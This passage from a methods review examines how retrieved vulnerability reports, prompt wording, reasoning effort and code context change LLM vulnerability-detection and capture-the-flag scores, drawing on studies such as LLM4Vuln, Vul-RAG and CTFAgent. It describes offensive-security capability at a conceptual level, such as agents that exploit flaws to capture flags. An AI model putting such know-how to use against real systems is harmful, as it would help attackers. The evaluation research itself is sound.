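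AISI has pointed out that a software bug can stop an agent from solving a task within its ability, so reviewers should read failed attempts as well. Some of these checks take little effort. For example, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) includes a text search for commands that the test machine couldn't find and a model-based search for refusals.

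## Adding and removing retrieved vulnerability knowledge

Retrieved reports can supply knowledge a model lacks about a kind of flaw, but they can also lead it to look for a flaw that isn't in the code. A change in the score shows only the net effect. To explain the change, an evaluator needs to know how the search chose the reports, whether they were relevant to the code, and how the prompt instructed the model to use them.

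### How the search chooses reports

A knowledge store may hold a thousand reports, far more than a prompt should contain, so a program has to pick a few. Many systems do this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a specialised model computes from a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. A common way to compare two embeddings, a and b, is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

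The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings are much longer, but suppose each had only two numbers and the target code's was (0.6, 0.8). A report at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.96 and a report at (1, 0) would have 0.6, so the search would rank the first report higher.

LLM4Vuln can search in two ways. To retrieve original reports, it matches code with code:

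1. Before the test, it computes an embedding of the vulnerable code behind each past report and stores it with the report.
2. It computes an embedding of the target code.
3. It finds the three stored pieces of code that are most similar.
4. It pastes the text of one matching report into the prompt, without the code, and asks for a verdict. It then does the same with each of the other two reports.

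To retrieve summaries, it looks for past code with a similar purpose to the target code. GPT-4.1 describes the purpose of each past piece of code and the root cause of its flaw, then describes the purpose of the target code. Each stored purpose description has 40 to 50 words and no names from the code. The search compares only the embeddings of the purpose descriptions, and the tested model receives the root causes for the three closest matches. For `read_invoice`, the description might be "read a stored document by name and return its contents". That could match a photo site's download function, where the root cause was a missing check that the requested file was inside the photo folder.

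Retrieval works best when a type of flaw tends to occur in code with a particular purpose. In the first version of their work, Sun and colleagues found that reports on price manipulation were easy to retrieve because the vulnerable functions all calculate prices and use similar variable names. Reports on overflows and divisions by zero were harder to retrieve because the embeddings did not relate mathematical notation well to natural language.

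The summary can also fail. In *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal*, Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues (2026) ran LLM4Vuln's summary step with a range of open models. One of them, Phi-4, returned the words "Code snippet" for every function. Every search would have used the same useless query, and an evaluator who saw only the final score might have blamed the knowledge store or the tested model.

*VulTriage* (2026) uses a different method to avoid comparing code with prose. It asks the model to guess up to two flaws that the code might have, then searches the CWE catalogue for descriptions that match the guesses. This makes attribution harder, because the search results depend on the vulnerability reasoning that the evaluator wants to measure. A model that guesses badly gets bad descriptions, so poor reasoning lowers its score both directly and through retrieval.

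### What retrieval did to the scores

On Solidity code, retrieved knowledge helped the three conventional models in LLM4Vuln and hurt the three reasoning models. These are mean F1 scores from the arms with extra context:

| Models and prompt | No knowledge | Original reports | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional, plain prompt | 9.3 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| Conventional, chain-of-thought | 18.8 | 18.8 | 21.3 |
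| Reasoning, plain prompt | 26.2 | 21.8 | 22.7 |
| Reasoning, chain-of-thought | 31.2 | 19.7 | 22.6 |

Summaries raised the conventional models' mean score by 7.5 points under the plain prompt but by only 2.5 under the chain-of-thought prompt. Results under the chain-of-thought prompt varied widely, as Phi-3 and Llama-3 nearly doubled their scores while GPT-4.1's fell by almost half.

The plain-prompt gain has little to do with telling vulnerable code from safe code. Phi-3 flagged every function as vulnerable with or without the summaries. Its F1 rose from 13.1 to 17.4 only because it named the right type of flaw in 40 of 153 vulnerable cases instead of 30. Llama-3 also flagged nearly every function either way, and went from 24 correct types to 41. A root cause from a similar program hints at the type of flaw, so these two models may simply have become better at guessing it.

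QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, shows the opposite pattern. Its largest fall under a plain prompt came in the arm without extra context:

| QwQ-32B, plain prompt, no context | No knowledge | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable code, right type | 102 | 47 |
| Vulnerable code, wrong type | 48 | 51 |
| Vulnerable code, called safe | 3 | 55 |
| Safe code, flagged | 147 | 64 |
| Safe code, called safe | 6 | 89 |
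| F1 | 45.3 | 29.8 |

With the summaries, QwQ-32B's F1 score fell sharply and it got worse at naming flaws, but it apparently got better at recognizing safe code. Without them, it flagged 98% of the vulnerable code and 96% of the safe code, so its verdicts barely distinguished the two. With them, it flagged 64% and 42%. The test has only 51 functions of each kind, so chance may explain part of this 22-point gap, though probably not all of it.

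Retrieval lowered the scores much more on the other languages. The next table pools the results of all six models, again with a plain prompt and extra context.

| Test cases | No knowledge | Original reports | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solidity | 18.4 | 18.2 | 19.9 |
| Java | 20.6 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| C/C++ | 25.1 | 12.5 | 16.8 |

In 89 of the 96 comparisons for Java and C/C++, adding knowledge reduced the number of flaws the model named correctly. The most extreme example is o4-mini on Java, which named the right flaw type in 54 of 138 vulnerable cases without added knowledge and in 1 with summaries.

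The first version of LLM4Vuln, which tested models from 2023 on Solidity, suggested a simpler rule, that summaries help and full reports distract. The part about full reports did not hold later for GPT-4.1, whose score rose from 4.3 to 13.9 with original reports. In the first version, only GPT-4 was also tested without retrieved knowledge. With a plain prompt and extra context, it scored 12.5 without retrieved knowledge, 9.6 with original reports and 18.0 with summaries. Only the direction of these effects can be compared with the later results, because the earlier test had no safe code and its recall formula ignored wrong-type detections.

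Showing the two models a report also had different effects. GPT-4 identified 68% of the vulnerable code as vulnerable without a report and 89% with an original report, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 45% to 39%. Sun and colleagues suggest that early models tended to treat a flaw mentioned in the prompt as present, while newer ones check whether the conditions for it hold. The different test cases could also have contributed, but the result suggests that a gain measured on one generation of models may not carry over to the next.

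### Irrelevant reports or a narrower question

Sun and colleagues attribute the difference between languages to the kinds of flaws found in each. Solidity flaws are often mistakes in business logic, for which a precedent is useful. Many Java and C/C++ flaws come from features of the language, which models have already learned about in training. This could explain why reports didn't help on Java, but not why they cut the score by more than two-thirds. If a model has learned about SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, giving it a report on a different flaw shouldn't remove that knowledge.

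Poor matches are a better candidate. When Sun and colleagues checked samples by hand, the retrieved knowledge fitted the real flaw in 68 of 100 Solidity cases but in only 36 of 100 Java cases, mostly ones involving SQL injection or cross-site scripting (running an attacker's script in another visitor's browser). Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues found that a generated store of 92 flaw types, probably the one for C/C++, included only 6 of the 23 types in the test cases. Those 6 accounted for 60 of the store's 920 entries. For most test cases, even a perfect search could not have returned a report on exactly the right type. Requiring an exact match may be too strict, because the CWE catalogue has many closely related entries and a report on a neighbouring type may still help.

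Poor matches may not explain the whole loss. If 36% of the retrieved Java reports were relevant, a model that accepted those and rejected the rest would name the right type in 36% of the vulnerable cases. The six models named it in 7%. On Solidity, they named it in 22% when 68% was possible. However, the published description does not make clear what counts as a case. If a case is a function with its three reports, and one relevant report was enough for the case to count as relevant, then as few as 12% of the Java reports and 23% of the Solidity reports may have been relevant. The models' results would then be close to the maximum possible.

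The prompt may also be responsible. LLM4Vuln changes its instructions when it adds knowledge, and the prompt then requests a judgement "based on" the one report or root cause supplied. A model could reasonably read this as asking only whether the code has that particular flaw.

Suppose the search for `read_invoice` returns reports on path traversal, SQL injection and a memory error, and the `download` page is in the prompt. A model that answers the narrow question perfectly will output yes for path traversal and no for the other two. LLM4Vuln scores each answer separately, so it records one flaw found and two missed, a recall of 33%. A practical scanner would combine the three answers and report the flaw.

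The narrow reading fits QwQ-32B's results on Solidity, where the model called far more code safe, especially code that really was safe. It also fits the reasoning models' intermediate steps, where Sun and colleagues saw that a model given a report of the wrong flaw would concentrate on that flaw, overlook others and answer that the code was safe. But it doesn't fully fit the Java results. With summaries, the six models named a wrong type in an average of 73 of 138 vulnerable cases, only slightly fewer than the 78 without them. A model that answered only the narrow question would have rejected an irrelevant report instead of naming a wrong flaw, so on Java the reports probably misled some models as well as narrowing the question.

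The control with unrelated reports suggested earlier would help to separate these effects, because it splits the total change in two:

F(matched) − F(none) = [F(unrelated) − F(none)] + [F(matched) − F(unrelated)]

The first bracket is the effect of having any report in the prompt, including the changed instruction, the extra length and the hint that something may be wrong. The second is the effect of the report's content. QwQ-32B's score fell by 15.5 points with matched reports, from 45.3 to 29.8. If it scored 20 with unrelated reports, having a report lowered the score by 25.3 points and relevant content raised it by 9.8. If it scored 30 with unrelated reports, the content made almost no difference. If it stayed at 45 with unrelated reports, the content of the matched reports caused the drop, perhaps because a nearly correct report is more misleading than an obviously irrelevant one.

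To isolate the instruction's effect, the evaluator would run the model with the unrelated reports twice, once with the "based on" wording and once with a request to look for any flaw. LLM4Vuln's data may already contain part of the answer. Each function has three answers, each based on a different report, so someone could label the reports as relevant or not and compare the answers within each function. This comparison holds the code, model and instruction fixed and needs no new runs.

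### Confirmed bugs without a comparison arm

Sun and colleagues also tried the Solidity version on real projects. A company that checks blockchain programs used it on four that paid rewards for reported flaws. After a brief manual review to remove factual errors, the team submitted 29 issues. Reviewers confirmed 14, and the rewards totaled $3,576.

The pilot is good evidence that the system is useful. Nearly half of the submitted reports were right, and Sun and colleagues judge that existing static analysis tools could have detected only one of the four confirmed flaws they describe in detail. But the pilot doesn't show whether, or how much, the retrieved knowledge helped, because nobody ran the bare model on the same four projects. The manual review also improved the confirmation rate by an unknown amount.

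One of the confirmed flaws shows how hard it is to tell whether retrieved knowledge helped. A function split a deposit equally between two currencies, although the receiving pool might need a different ratio. The retrieved root cause described another mistake, in how a pool calculates depositors' shares when the proportions don't match. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that a partial match can help. It may have helped here, since both mistakes concern proportions in a pool, but the model might just as easily have noticed the equal split without it.

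A fair comparison would run the system with and without retrieval on the same projects, submit the same number of issues from each version, and hide from the reviewers which version produced each issue. With about 29 issues per version, the comparison could still detect only a large difference. If 14 were right with one version and 9 with the other, the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

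### Vul-RAG and the limits of better matches

*Vul-RAG* (2024) takes more care over what the model does with a report. Its store contains lessons from past flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. GPT-3.5 wrote them by comparing vulnerable code with its fix, and each lesson records what the code does, what caused the flaw and how the developers repaired it. The search relies on shared words instead of embeddings. For each retrieved lesson, the model then answers two questions:

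1. Does the target code show the cause of this flaw?
2. Does it already contain the repair?

If the cause is present and the repair is missing, the system labels the code vulnerable and stops. If none of the lessons leads to that result, it labels the code safe. For the patched `read_invoice`, a model should recognise the folder check as the repair and label the function safe. Vul-RAG combines the answers into one verdict, so an irrelevant lesson doesn't count as a missed flaw if a later one applies.

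The original experiments compared Vul-RAG with GPT-4 alone and with GPT-4 given similar code, and Vul-RAG did better than both on every measure. The comparison with similar code suggests that the form of the knowledge matters as well as its presence. In a user study, the lessons also raised people's accuracy from 60% to 77%.

Even with these gains, the system scored low. With GPT-4o, its best model, Vul-RAG judged both versions correctly in 32% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each version. *Revisiting Vul-RAG* (Kaniewski, Schmidt and Heer, 2026) kept the same knowledge store and tested the system with other open models on 586 pairs. The best model reached 29%, which is barely distinguishable from coin-flipping because the margin of error with that many pairs is about 4 points. Neither larger nor newer models did much better. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters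 scored 25%, the same as a version with 30 billion.

This experiment varies the model and keeps the retrieved knowledge fixed, the reverse of an ablation. Changing the model made little difference within this system, but the experiment can't show what the knowledge contributed because it included no runs without it. The fixed store may also have limited every model, since GPT-3.5 wrote its lessons and some were vague. Vul-RAG may also have an advantage because it uses a separate store and test set for each of ten flaw types. If the search for a test case covers only the store for its own type, the system is given the flaw type, which someone scanning unfamiliar code wouldn't know.

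Kaniewski, Krämer and colleagues then compared five retrieval systems on the same PrimeVul pairs, using a shared pool of 22 open models. They left out LLM4Vuln because it depends on GPT-4.1 for summaries and grading. Across the five models that gave readable answers under every system, Vul-RAG averaged 20% of pairs correct, VulTriage 12% and the other three between 3% and 8%. VulTriage had reported 34% with GPT-4o, but only five of the 22 open models followed its output format reliably enough to score. Much of the published result therefore depended on the model, including its ability to follow instructions.

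The study's most informative arm replaced the search with ideal knowledge, so the models almost always had the right material. They still got only 51% of pairs right. This is about twice the rate expected from random guessing, so better searches could help a great deal. But the models got about half of the pairs wrong even with the right knowledge in the prompt, and better searches can't fix those errors. The 51% doesn't measure unaided reasoning either, because ideal knowledge tells the models which flaw to look for.

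An evaluator can therefore learn more from four knowledge arms (none, unrelated, retrieved and ideal) than from two. The gap between the scores with retrieved and ideal knowledge measures how much performance is lost to imperfect retrieval. The model, the prompt and any missing context account for the remaining gap between the score with ideal knowledge and a perfect score.

### Knowing a technique and using it

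If a model already knows what is in a report, retrieving the report can help only by prompting the model to recall it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, tested knowledge separately from its use. They had GPT-4 extract techniques from 1,084 published solutions to capture-the-flag tasks, kept 1,996 techniques after filtering, and wrote two questions about each. One question describes a situation and offers four possible commands or methods, and the other describes the same situation without the options.

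| Questions answered correctly | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 51% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86% | 52% |
| Llama-3-70b | 87% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 79% | 35% |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 79% | 30% |
| Five students, on a sample | 63% | 33% |

Ji, Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had learned most of the techniques but struggled to match them to a situation. Guessing can't explain the gap, because a model that knew nothing would get only about 25% when given answer options. But the students' scores also fell by about half, so part of the gap is probably because open questions are harder for anyone. The grading was also strict, since an answer counted only if it would work unchanged.

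The team then built an agent, CTFAgent, that retrieves techniques at two points. When the agent reads a file, it searches for vulnerable code similar to the code in the file and retrieves the two closest techniques. When it proposes an attack, it uses the proposal to search for instructions on carrying out the attack. In one example, the agent read a program that accepted more input than it had room for. The first search returned a note on this type of flaw, and the second returned a sample input that the agent used to capture the flag.

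CTFAgent also has better tools than the basic command line. It can hold a live exchange with a remote server, and it has a stronger decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into something readable. The team removed retrieval and the improved tools separately and ran GPT-4-Turbo once on each of 100 tasks:

| Tasks solved | Basic tools | Improved tools |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 39 | 59 |
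| Retrieval | 61 | 73 |

Retrieval added 22 solved tasks with the basic tools and 14 with the improved ones. The two components' benefits overlap, since they added 22 and 20 tasks to the baseline separately but only 34 together. The baseline score of 39 needs some caution because it comes from an earlier agent framework, not from CTFAgent with both components removed. Other differences between the two agents could account for part of the gains over the baseline. Removing one component from the full system gives a cleaner comparison. The system solved 14 fewer tasks without retrieval and 12 fewer without the improved tools. On a harder set of 200 tasks, the full system solved 18, compared with 13 without retrieval and 8 without the improved tools.

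The team also recorded whether the agent had identified the flaw, even if it never captured the flag. The full system identified it in 82 of the 100 tasks, compared with 76 without retrieval and 69 without the improved tools. These counts suggest that the tools mattered at least as much for finding the flaw as for exploiting it, perhaps because a better decompiler gives the model clearer code to read, although Ji, Wu and colleagues interpret the tools as helping mainly with exploitation. Retrieval mattered more for exploiting a flaw than for finding it. With retrieval, the agent captured the flag in 73 of the 82 tasks where it had identified the flaw (89%), compared with 59 of 76 (78%) without it.

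The ablation also doesn't fully separate knowledge from tools, because the improved tools come with handwritten hints, such as advice to look at the decompiled code before analysing a program. These hints are expert knowledge, so some of the 12 tasks credited to the tools may have been solved because of the hints. Anyone repeating the experiment should test the hints separately and remove any published solutions to the test tasks from the retrieval store.

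### Tracing an answer to the retrieved text

These experiments all estimate the effect of knowledge by running the model again without it. In *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) instead try to estimate from a single answer how much of it depends on retrieved text. A model represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). A token's vector is linearly dependent if it equals a weighted sum of the other tokens' vectors, and independent otherwise. LEA checks each answer token for dependence twice, first alongside the question and the rest of the answer, and then with the retrieved text added.

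| Without the retrieved text | With the retrieved text | LEA credits |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | The model's own knowledge |
| Independent | Dependent | The retrieved text |
| Dependent | Dependent | The question |

LEA attributed 61% of one answer about a 2025 flaw to the retrieved text, 26% to the model's own knowledge and 13% to the question. Fayyazi and colleagues applied the method to four open models and 100 serious CVEs from 2016 to 2025. In a control much like the unrelated-report arm, they replaced the specific information with a general definition of a CVE, and the share credited to retrieved text fell sharply, as it should.

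LEA uses the vectors at the model's first layer, before the model has combined the words with one another. In later layers, almost every token counts as independent and the distinction disappears. A first-layer vector mostly shows which word it stands for, so LEA probably measures how far the answer's wording can be rebuilt from the retrieved text. If a model would have written "path traversal" anyway, and the report also contains those words, LEA may attribute the phrase to the report. A long report also provides more vectors to build from, so LEA may attribute more of the answer to a long report than to a short one, regardless of content. The control was only two sentences long, which may have contributed to the fall.

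This test also differs from vulnerability detection because each question gave only a CVE number and asked how an attacker could exploit the flaw. A model that didn't remember the entry had nothing to reason from. Without retrieval, Gemma-3-27B answered a question about a 2016 flaw in how an operating system handles network connections by describing a fault in Microsoft's graphics software. Retrieved text may matter much less when the prompt contains code the model can analyse.

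Even an accurate measure of how much of an explanation's wording came from a report would not show how much the report affected the score. The report might supply most of the words without changing the verdict, or it might change only the word "safe" to "vulnerable". LEA could help an analyst notice an answer that did not use its sources, but an evaluator still has to remove the report and run the model again to find out whether it changed the verdict.

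## Changing the prompt

The instructions in a prompt may also add knowledge, so removing retrieved reports doesn't remove all of it. DeepSec's prompt, for example, includes a table of vulnerability categories. An evaluator therefore has to work out what knowledge each prompt supplies before comparing them.

### What a prompt can contain

*Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection and Repair* (2024), a review of early work, lists several kinds of content that researchers put into prompts, including roles, step-by-step instructions, worked examples and extra information about the code. Practical prompts often add lists of flaw types and rules for rejecting false alarms. For `read_invoice`, the options might look like this:

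| Content | Possible wording | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You are a security reviewer" | A hint that there may be something to find |
| Procedure | "State where each input comes from, then decide" | An order of work |
| Example | Another shop's download function, with its flaw explained | Knowledge, and a pattern to copy |
| List of flaw types | "Check for path traversal and SQL injection" | Knowledge of what to look for |
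| Rule against false alarms | "Report a flaw only if an outsider controls the input" | A stricter standard for saying yes |

Examples in a prompt can provide a lot of outside help. *To Err is Machine* (2024) used worked examples whose reasoning steps came from CVE descriptions or static analysis output. If a model does better with such examples, an evaluator might credit the step-by-step format for a gain that came from the expert descriptions.

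### When a list of flaw types counts as knowledge

In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw. They used five prompts. Two asked for any flaw in the OWASP Top 10, a public list of common web security risks; one was simple, and the other was more advanced and had a four-step procedure. Another two were identical to these except that they named the type of flaw the plugin actually had. The fifth was little more than "Find vuln." Naming the type generally helped, while the four-step procedure made little difference overall.

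Neef and colleagues consider the hint acceptable because a user could repeat the prompt for each common type of vulnerability. But covering ten types would take ten runs, each of which could raise a false alarm. The experiment doesn't show how many false alarms to expect, because the team checked only whether each report contained the known flaw.

Lu and colleagues also found that naming the class of flaw generally improved models' scores for correct reasoning, especially for stronger models. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tests whether models can detect threats from inside a company. All four models spotted a case of telephone fraud under the official prompt. When the researchers removed the list of threat categories, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 missed it. Adding worked examples restored detection, but one example covered the same kind of fraud, so the models may only have matched the pattern.

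A simple rule is to count facts about flaws as knowledge, K, and instructions about how to work or answer as the prompt scheme, P. Under this rule, the two pairs of WordPress prompts differ in K. An evaluator could reasonably count a fixed list of flaw types as P instead, as long as they state this in the report. A flaw type chosen to match each test case reveals part of the answer, so it needs a separate arm, like the ideal knowledge discussed earlier.

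### Plain and chain-of-thought prompts in LLM4Vuln

Asking for the reasoning before the verdict could help because a model writes its answer in order, so an explanation written after the verdict can't affect it. This should help reasoning models less, since they already work through the code before answering.

For each language, three models and six combinations of knowledge and context give 18 comparisons per group. Sun and colleagues report these counts for the switch from the plain prompt to chain-of-thought:

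| Language and models | Right detections rose | False alarms fell |
|---|---|---|
| Solidity, non-reasoning | 11 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Solidity, reasoning | 7 | 12 |
| Java, non-reasoning | 7 | 12 |
| Java, reasoning | 9 | 12 |
| C/C++, non-reasoning | 11 | 10 |
| C/C++, reasoning | 9 | 11 |

Correct detections rose in half of the comparisons (54 of 108). The results for false alarms look better, and Sun and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought makes predictions more reliable. However, three of the false-alarm counts don't match their detailed results. On Solidity, the detailed results show false alarms falling in 8 and 11 comparisons, while the counts given are 12 and 12. For reasoning models on C/C++, they show falls in 13 comparisons, while the count given is 11.

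A fall in false alarms may also just mean that the model flags less code of every kind. On Solidity, with extra context and no retrieved knowledge, chain-of-thought cut o4-mini's false alarms from 102 to 69 of 153 safe cases, but it also cut the number of vulnerable cases flagged from 126 to 84 of 153. The gap between the two rates shrank from 16 percentage points to 10, so o4-mini flagged less code without getting better at distinguishing vulnerable cases from safe ones.

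GPT-4.1 changed in the opposite direction. In the same arm, it flagged more safe code (75 cases, up from 57), but it also named the right flaw in 51 vulnerable cases, up from 6. Its F1 rose from 4 to 31. An evaluator who used only the plain prompt would have badly underestimated it.

Phi-3 accounts for 6 of the 11 increases in correct detections among non-reasoning models on Solidity. The other non-reasoning models improved in only 5 of 12 comparisons. Phi-3's gains are of little practical use because it flagged nearly every function with either prompt, so the new prompt could change little except the type of flaw the model named. With neither context nor retrieved knowledge, the number of cases in which Phi-3 named the right type rose from 33 to 45.

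Newer models can have the same problem. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which promotes its authors' specialised model, reports that four of six frontier models found at least 95% of the vulnerable C functions, but their precision was 58% or less.

### Four prompts on C and C++ projects

*Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2025) compares four prompts, none with worked examples, on 593 flaws from projects such as the Linux kernel and Mozilla. Its framework, VulnSage, uses the vulnerable and patched versions of each piece of code.

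- Baseline: answer yes or no and list any CWE numbers, without explanation.
- Chain-of-thought: follow six steps, from the structure of the code to a decision and suggested fixes.
- Think: write out possible problems and doubts in one section, then an assessment in another.
- Think & Verify: analyse the code up to three times, give a confidence score, and recheck the findings once confidence reaches 90%.

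These are the average accuracies of the ten open models, two of which were reasoning models:

| Prompt | Vulnerable code, all models | Vulnerable code, reasoning models | Patched code, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 36.7% | 65.9% | 34.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 44.9% | 33.4% | 54.9% |
| Think | 55.5% | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Think & Verify | 57.9% | 48.7% | 57.7% |

Accuracy on vulnerable code rose by an average of 21 points, but some models improved and others got worse. Under the baseline prompt, DeepSeek-v2 got 94% of the vulnerable versions right and Qwen2.5-coder 32B got 1%, apparently because DeepSeek-v2 nearly always answered yes and Qwen nearly always answered no. Think & Verify brought them to 56% and 53%. The two reasoning models got worse on vulnerable code and much better on patched code, which suggests that they, like DeepSeek-v2, answered yes less often than before.

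The baseline scores on patched code also look too low. Codellama 34B got only 3% of the vulnerable versions right, so it must usually have answered that the code was not vulnerable. It should then have done very well on patched code, but its recorded score is 47%. On a small set of flaws from 2025, the same model scored 0% on vulnerable code and 100% on patched code, as one would expect.

For nine of the ten models, the baseline score on vulnerable code plus twice the baseline score on patched code is between 98% and 106%. This pattern would appear if the models gave almost the same answer to both versions and a scoring error halved their baseline scores on patched code. Doubling those scores would raise their average to 68% and turn Think & Verify's reported 24-point gain on patched code into a 10-point loss.

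Models also left fewer answers undecided with Think & Verify (9%) than with chain-of-thought (20%), so some of its advantage over chain-of-thought may come from models giving a definite answer more often. VulnSage is good evidence that prompts change how models answer, but weak evidence that a longer procedure improves their reasoning.

### How much the wording matters

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) cites many studies in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning altered a model's output. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied vulnerability detection by keeping the code fixed and varying the text around it. They tested eight models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 435 pairs of vulnerable and safe C/C++ functions. They compared a prompt that opened by explaining that correctly identifying safe code prevents delays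 with one that opened by warning that a missed flaw can lead to a security breach. In a second comparison, they asked the models either to verify that the code followed secure coding guidelines or to identify violations.

The more alarming wording raised recall for every model, by 5.6 to 36.3 points, and raised false alarms by nearly the same amount. Compared with the opening about delays, the warning about breaches raised GPT 5.2's recall by 21.5 points and its false alarms by 21.7. These shifts are much larger than the typical variation of about 3 points between repeated runs. Shahriar and colleagues limited explanations to ten words, and models allowed to write out their reasoning might be less easily swayed.

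Information about earlier checks had a similar effect on some models. Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that an automated analysis had marked the code vulnerable, rather than safe, raised its recall by 28 points and its false alarm rate by 32. GPT 5.2's recall and false alarm rate both fell by about 10 points. These effects matter for scanners that pass one stage's findings to the next.

An evaluator who compares prompts by recall alone would choose the one that makes the model flag the most code. The net score on pairs of vulnerable and fixed code avoids this problem. Some prompts do make models more accurate. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, a revised prompt improved most models' F1 by reducing false alarms, often without missing more attacks.

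### Reasoning effort

Many current models have an effort setting that does some of what a chain-of-thought prompt used to do. Its measured effect varies widely:

| Model and test | Change in effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, locating flawed Rust lines | Low to high | F1 changed by −0.2 points (margin −6.0 to 5.1) |
| Qwen 3.8, C/C++ functions | Raised to medium | Recall stayed at 45%, at nearly four times the running time |
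| Claude Sonnet 5.5, 49 pairs | Medium to extra high | Recall rose from 60% to 76%, at 4.7 times the cost |
| GLM-5.1, reaching a chosen branch, with feedback | Low to high | Success rose from 25% to 38% |
| GLM-5.1, same task without feedback | Low to high | Success rose from 7% to 18% |

The first result comes from *RustMizan* and the next two from *SBVUL* (2026), which also found that higher effort didn't help DeepSeek V4.1. The GLM-5.1 results come from *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent has to find an input that makes a program take a particular path. It used 60 tasks with one attempt at each, so chance may explain much of the difference. Without feedback, medium effort did worse than low.

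Higher effort also uses more tokens, so a gain from it is partly due to the budget, B. To learn what a chain-of-thought prompt adds to a reasoning model, an evaluator should compare it with the plain prompt at the same effort setting.

### Choosing and testing the prompts

1. List what each prompt contains, so that two arms meant to test a procedure don't also differ in their lists of flaw types.
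2. Tune the prompts on separate cases, with equal effort for every model. For example, allow ten candidate prompts per model and the same 50 tuning cases. Otherwise, a team that usually works with one company's models may give them an advantage.
3. Fix the exact wording, output format and effort setting before seeing any test results.
4. Write three to five paraphrases of each prompt and check that they really ask for the same thing. "Verify that the code is safe" and "find the flaws" do not.
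5. Report the average and range across paraphrases, along with the shares of vulnerable and safe code that the model flagged.

The paraphrases are more useful in matched pairs. Suppose three plain wordings score 38, 42 and 46, and adding the same step-by-step instruction to each gives 41, 45 and 49. Each pair shows a gain of 3 points, but someone who compares only the two ranges may dismiss the instruction because the ranges overlap so much. The evaluator still needs enough test cases to rule out chance.

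### One shared prompt or one for each model

A shared prompt keeps the instructions constant but may suit one model better than another. In the WordPress test, Claude Opus 4.6 did best with the prompts that named the type of flaw, while MiniMax M2.5 did best with the simple general prompt and worst with the advanced prompt that named the type. Each model had only 12 runs per prompt, so these rankings are uncertain. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* also found that a prompt's effect depended on the model, and warns that comparisons based on a single prompt may be inaccurate.

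Fitting a prompt to each model reduces this problem, but the result then depends partly on the skill and luck of whoever did the fitting. These invented scores show how the choice can decide the winner:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt fitted to A | 50 | 42 |
| Prompt fitted to B | 40 | 52 |

A scores 8 points higher than B with the first prompt and 12 points lower with the second. When each model uses its own prompt, B scores 2 points higher, which could easily be due to chance or slightly better tuning.

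A company that wants to swap models without rewriting its software should compare them using its existing prompt. An official estimating what attackers could do needs prompts fitted to each model, because attackers will adapt theirs. To find out how much of a difference in scores is due to the models, an evaluator should run every fitted prompt on every model, as in the table.

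## Changing how much of the program the model sees

Whether `read_invoice` is vulnerable depends on its caller, `download`, so a fair test has to supply `download` or let the model look for it. Otherwise, a capable model can look weak. But an evaluator who supplies only `download` has picked the one function that matters out of the thousands in a real shop's code. Finding that function may be the hardest part of the job, so doing it for the model can make a weak model look capable.

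### Too little code and too much help

*Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* gives a real example of a model judging a function without seeing other code it needed. In CVE-2017-7875, a function stores the length of a message in an integer type that can't exceed 65,535. A longer message makes the count wrap around to a small value, so the program reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it. The fix uses a larger type. When GPT-4o saw only the fixed function, it warned that the request for memory might fail and leave the program with an invalid address. Code in another function shuts the program down if that happens. The answer counts as a false alarm, although nobody could have ruled out the problem from the fixed function alone.

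With that other function added, GPT-4o correctly labeled the original version vulnerable, but for the wrong reason. Its explanation was that the message might be shorter than 12 bytes, which the rest of the program never allows.

Estimates of how often outside code matters vary. *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories* cites an estimate that 24.3% of vulnerabilities in real C/C++ projects span several functions, typically across 2.8 levels of calls. Risse and colleagues found that all 151 of their confirmed vulnerabilities required outside information. The two figures probably measure different things, since a flaw can be entirely inside one function but harmless unless a caller passes in a dangerous value.

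Evaluators usually know where the flaw is, and it is easy to use that knowledge when choosing the context. For the invented shop, the options range widely:

| What the model receives | What it still has to do |
|---|---|
| The whole shop | Find the function, its caller and the flaw |
| The file containing `read_invoice` | Pick out the function and guess who calls it |
| `read_invoice` alone | Guess who calls it |
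| `read_invoice` and all its callers | Check whether any caller passes in a visitor's text |
| `read_invoice` and `download`, with the visitor's input marked | Recognise path traversal |

Showing the model only `read_invoice` instead of the whole shop program both removes evidence and gives a hint, so we can't tell from a change in the score which had more effect.

### Small and uneven effects in LLM4Vuln

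Context raised the number of correctly named flaws in 22 of Sun and colleagues' 36 comparisons for Solidity, 18 of 36 for Java and 28 of 36 for C/C++. It lowered the number in 15 comparisons for Java and 7 for C/C++. The next table averages the six models' results with a plain prompt and no retrieved knowledge.

| Test cases | Right flaw type named | Vulnerable code flagged | Safe code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
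| Solidity, function only | 24% | 83% | 81% |
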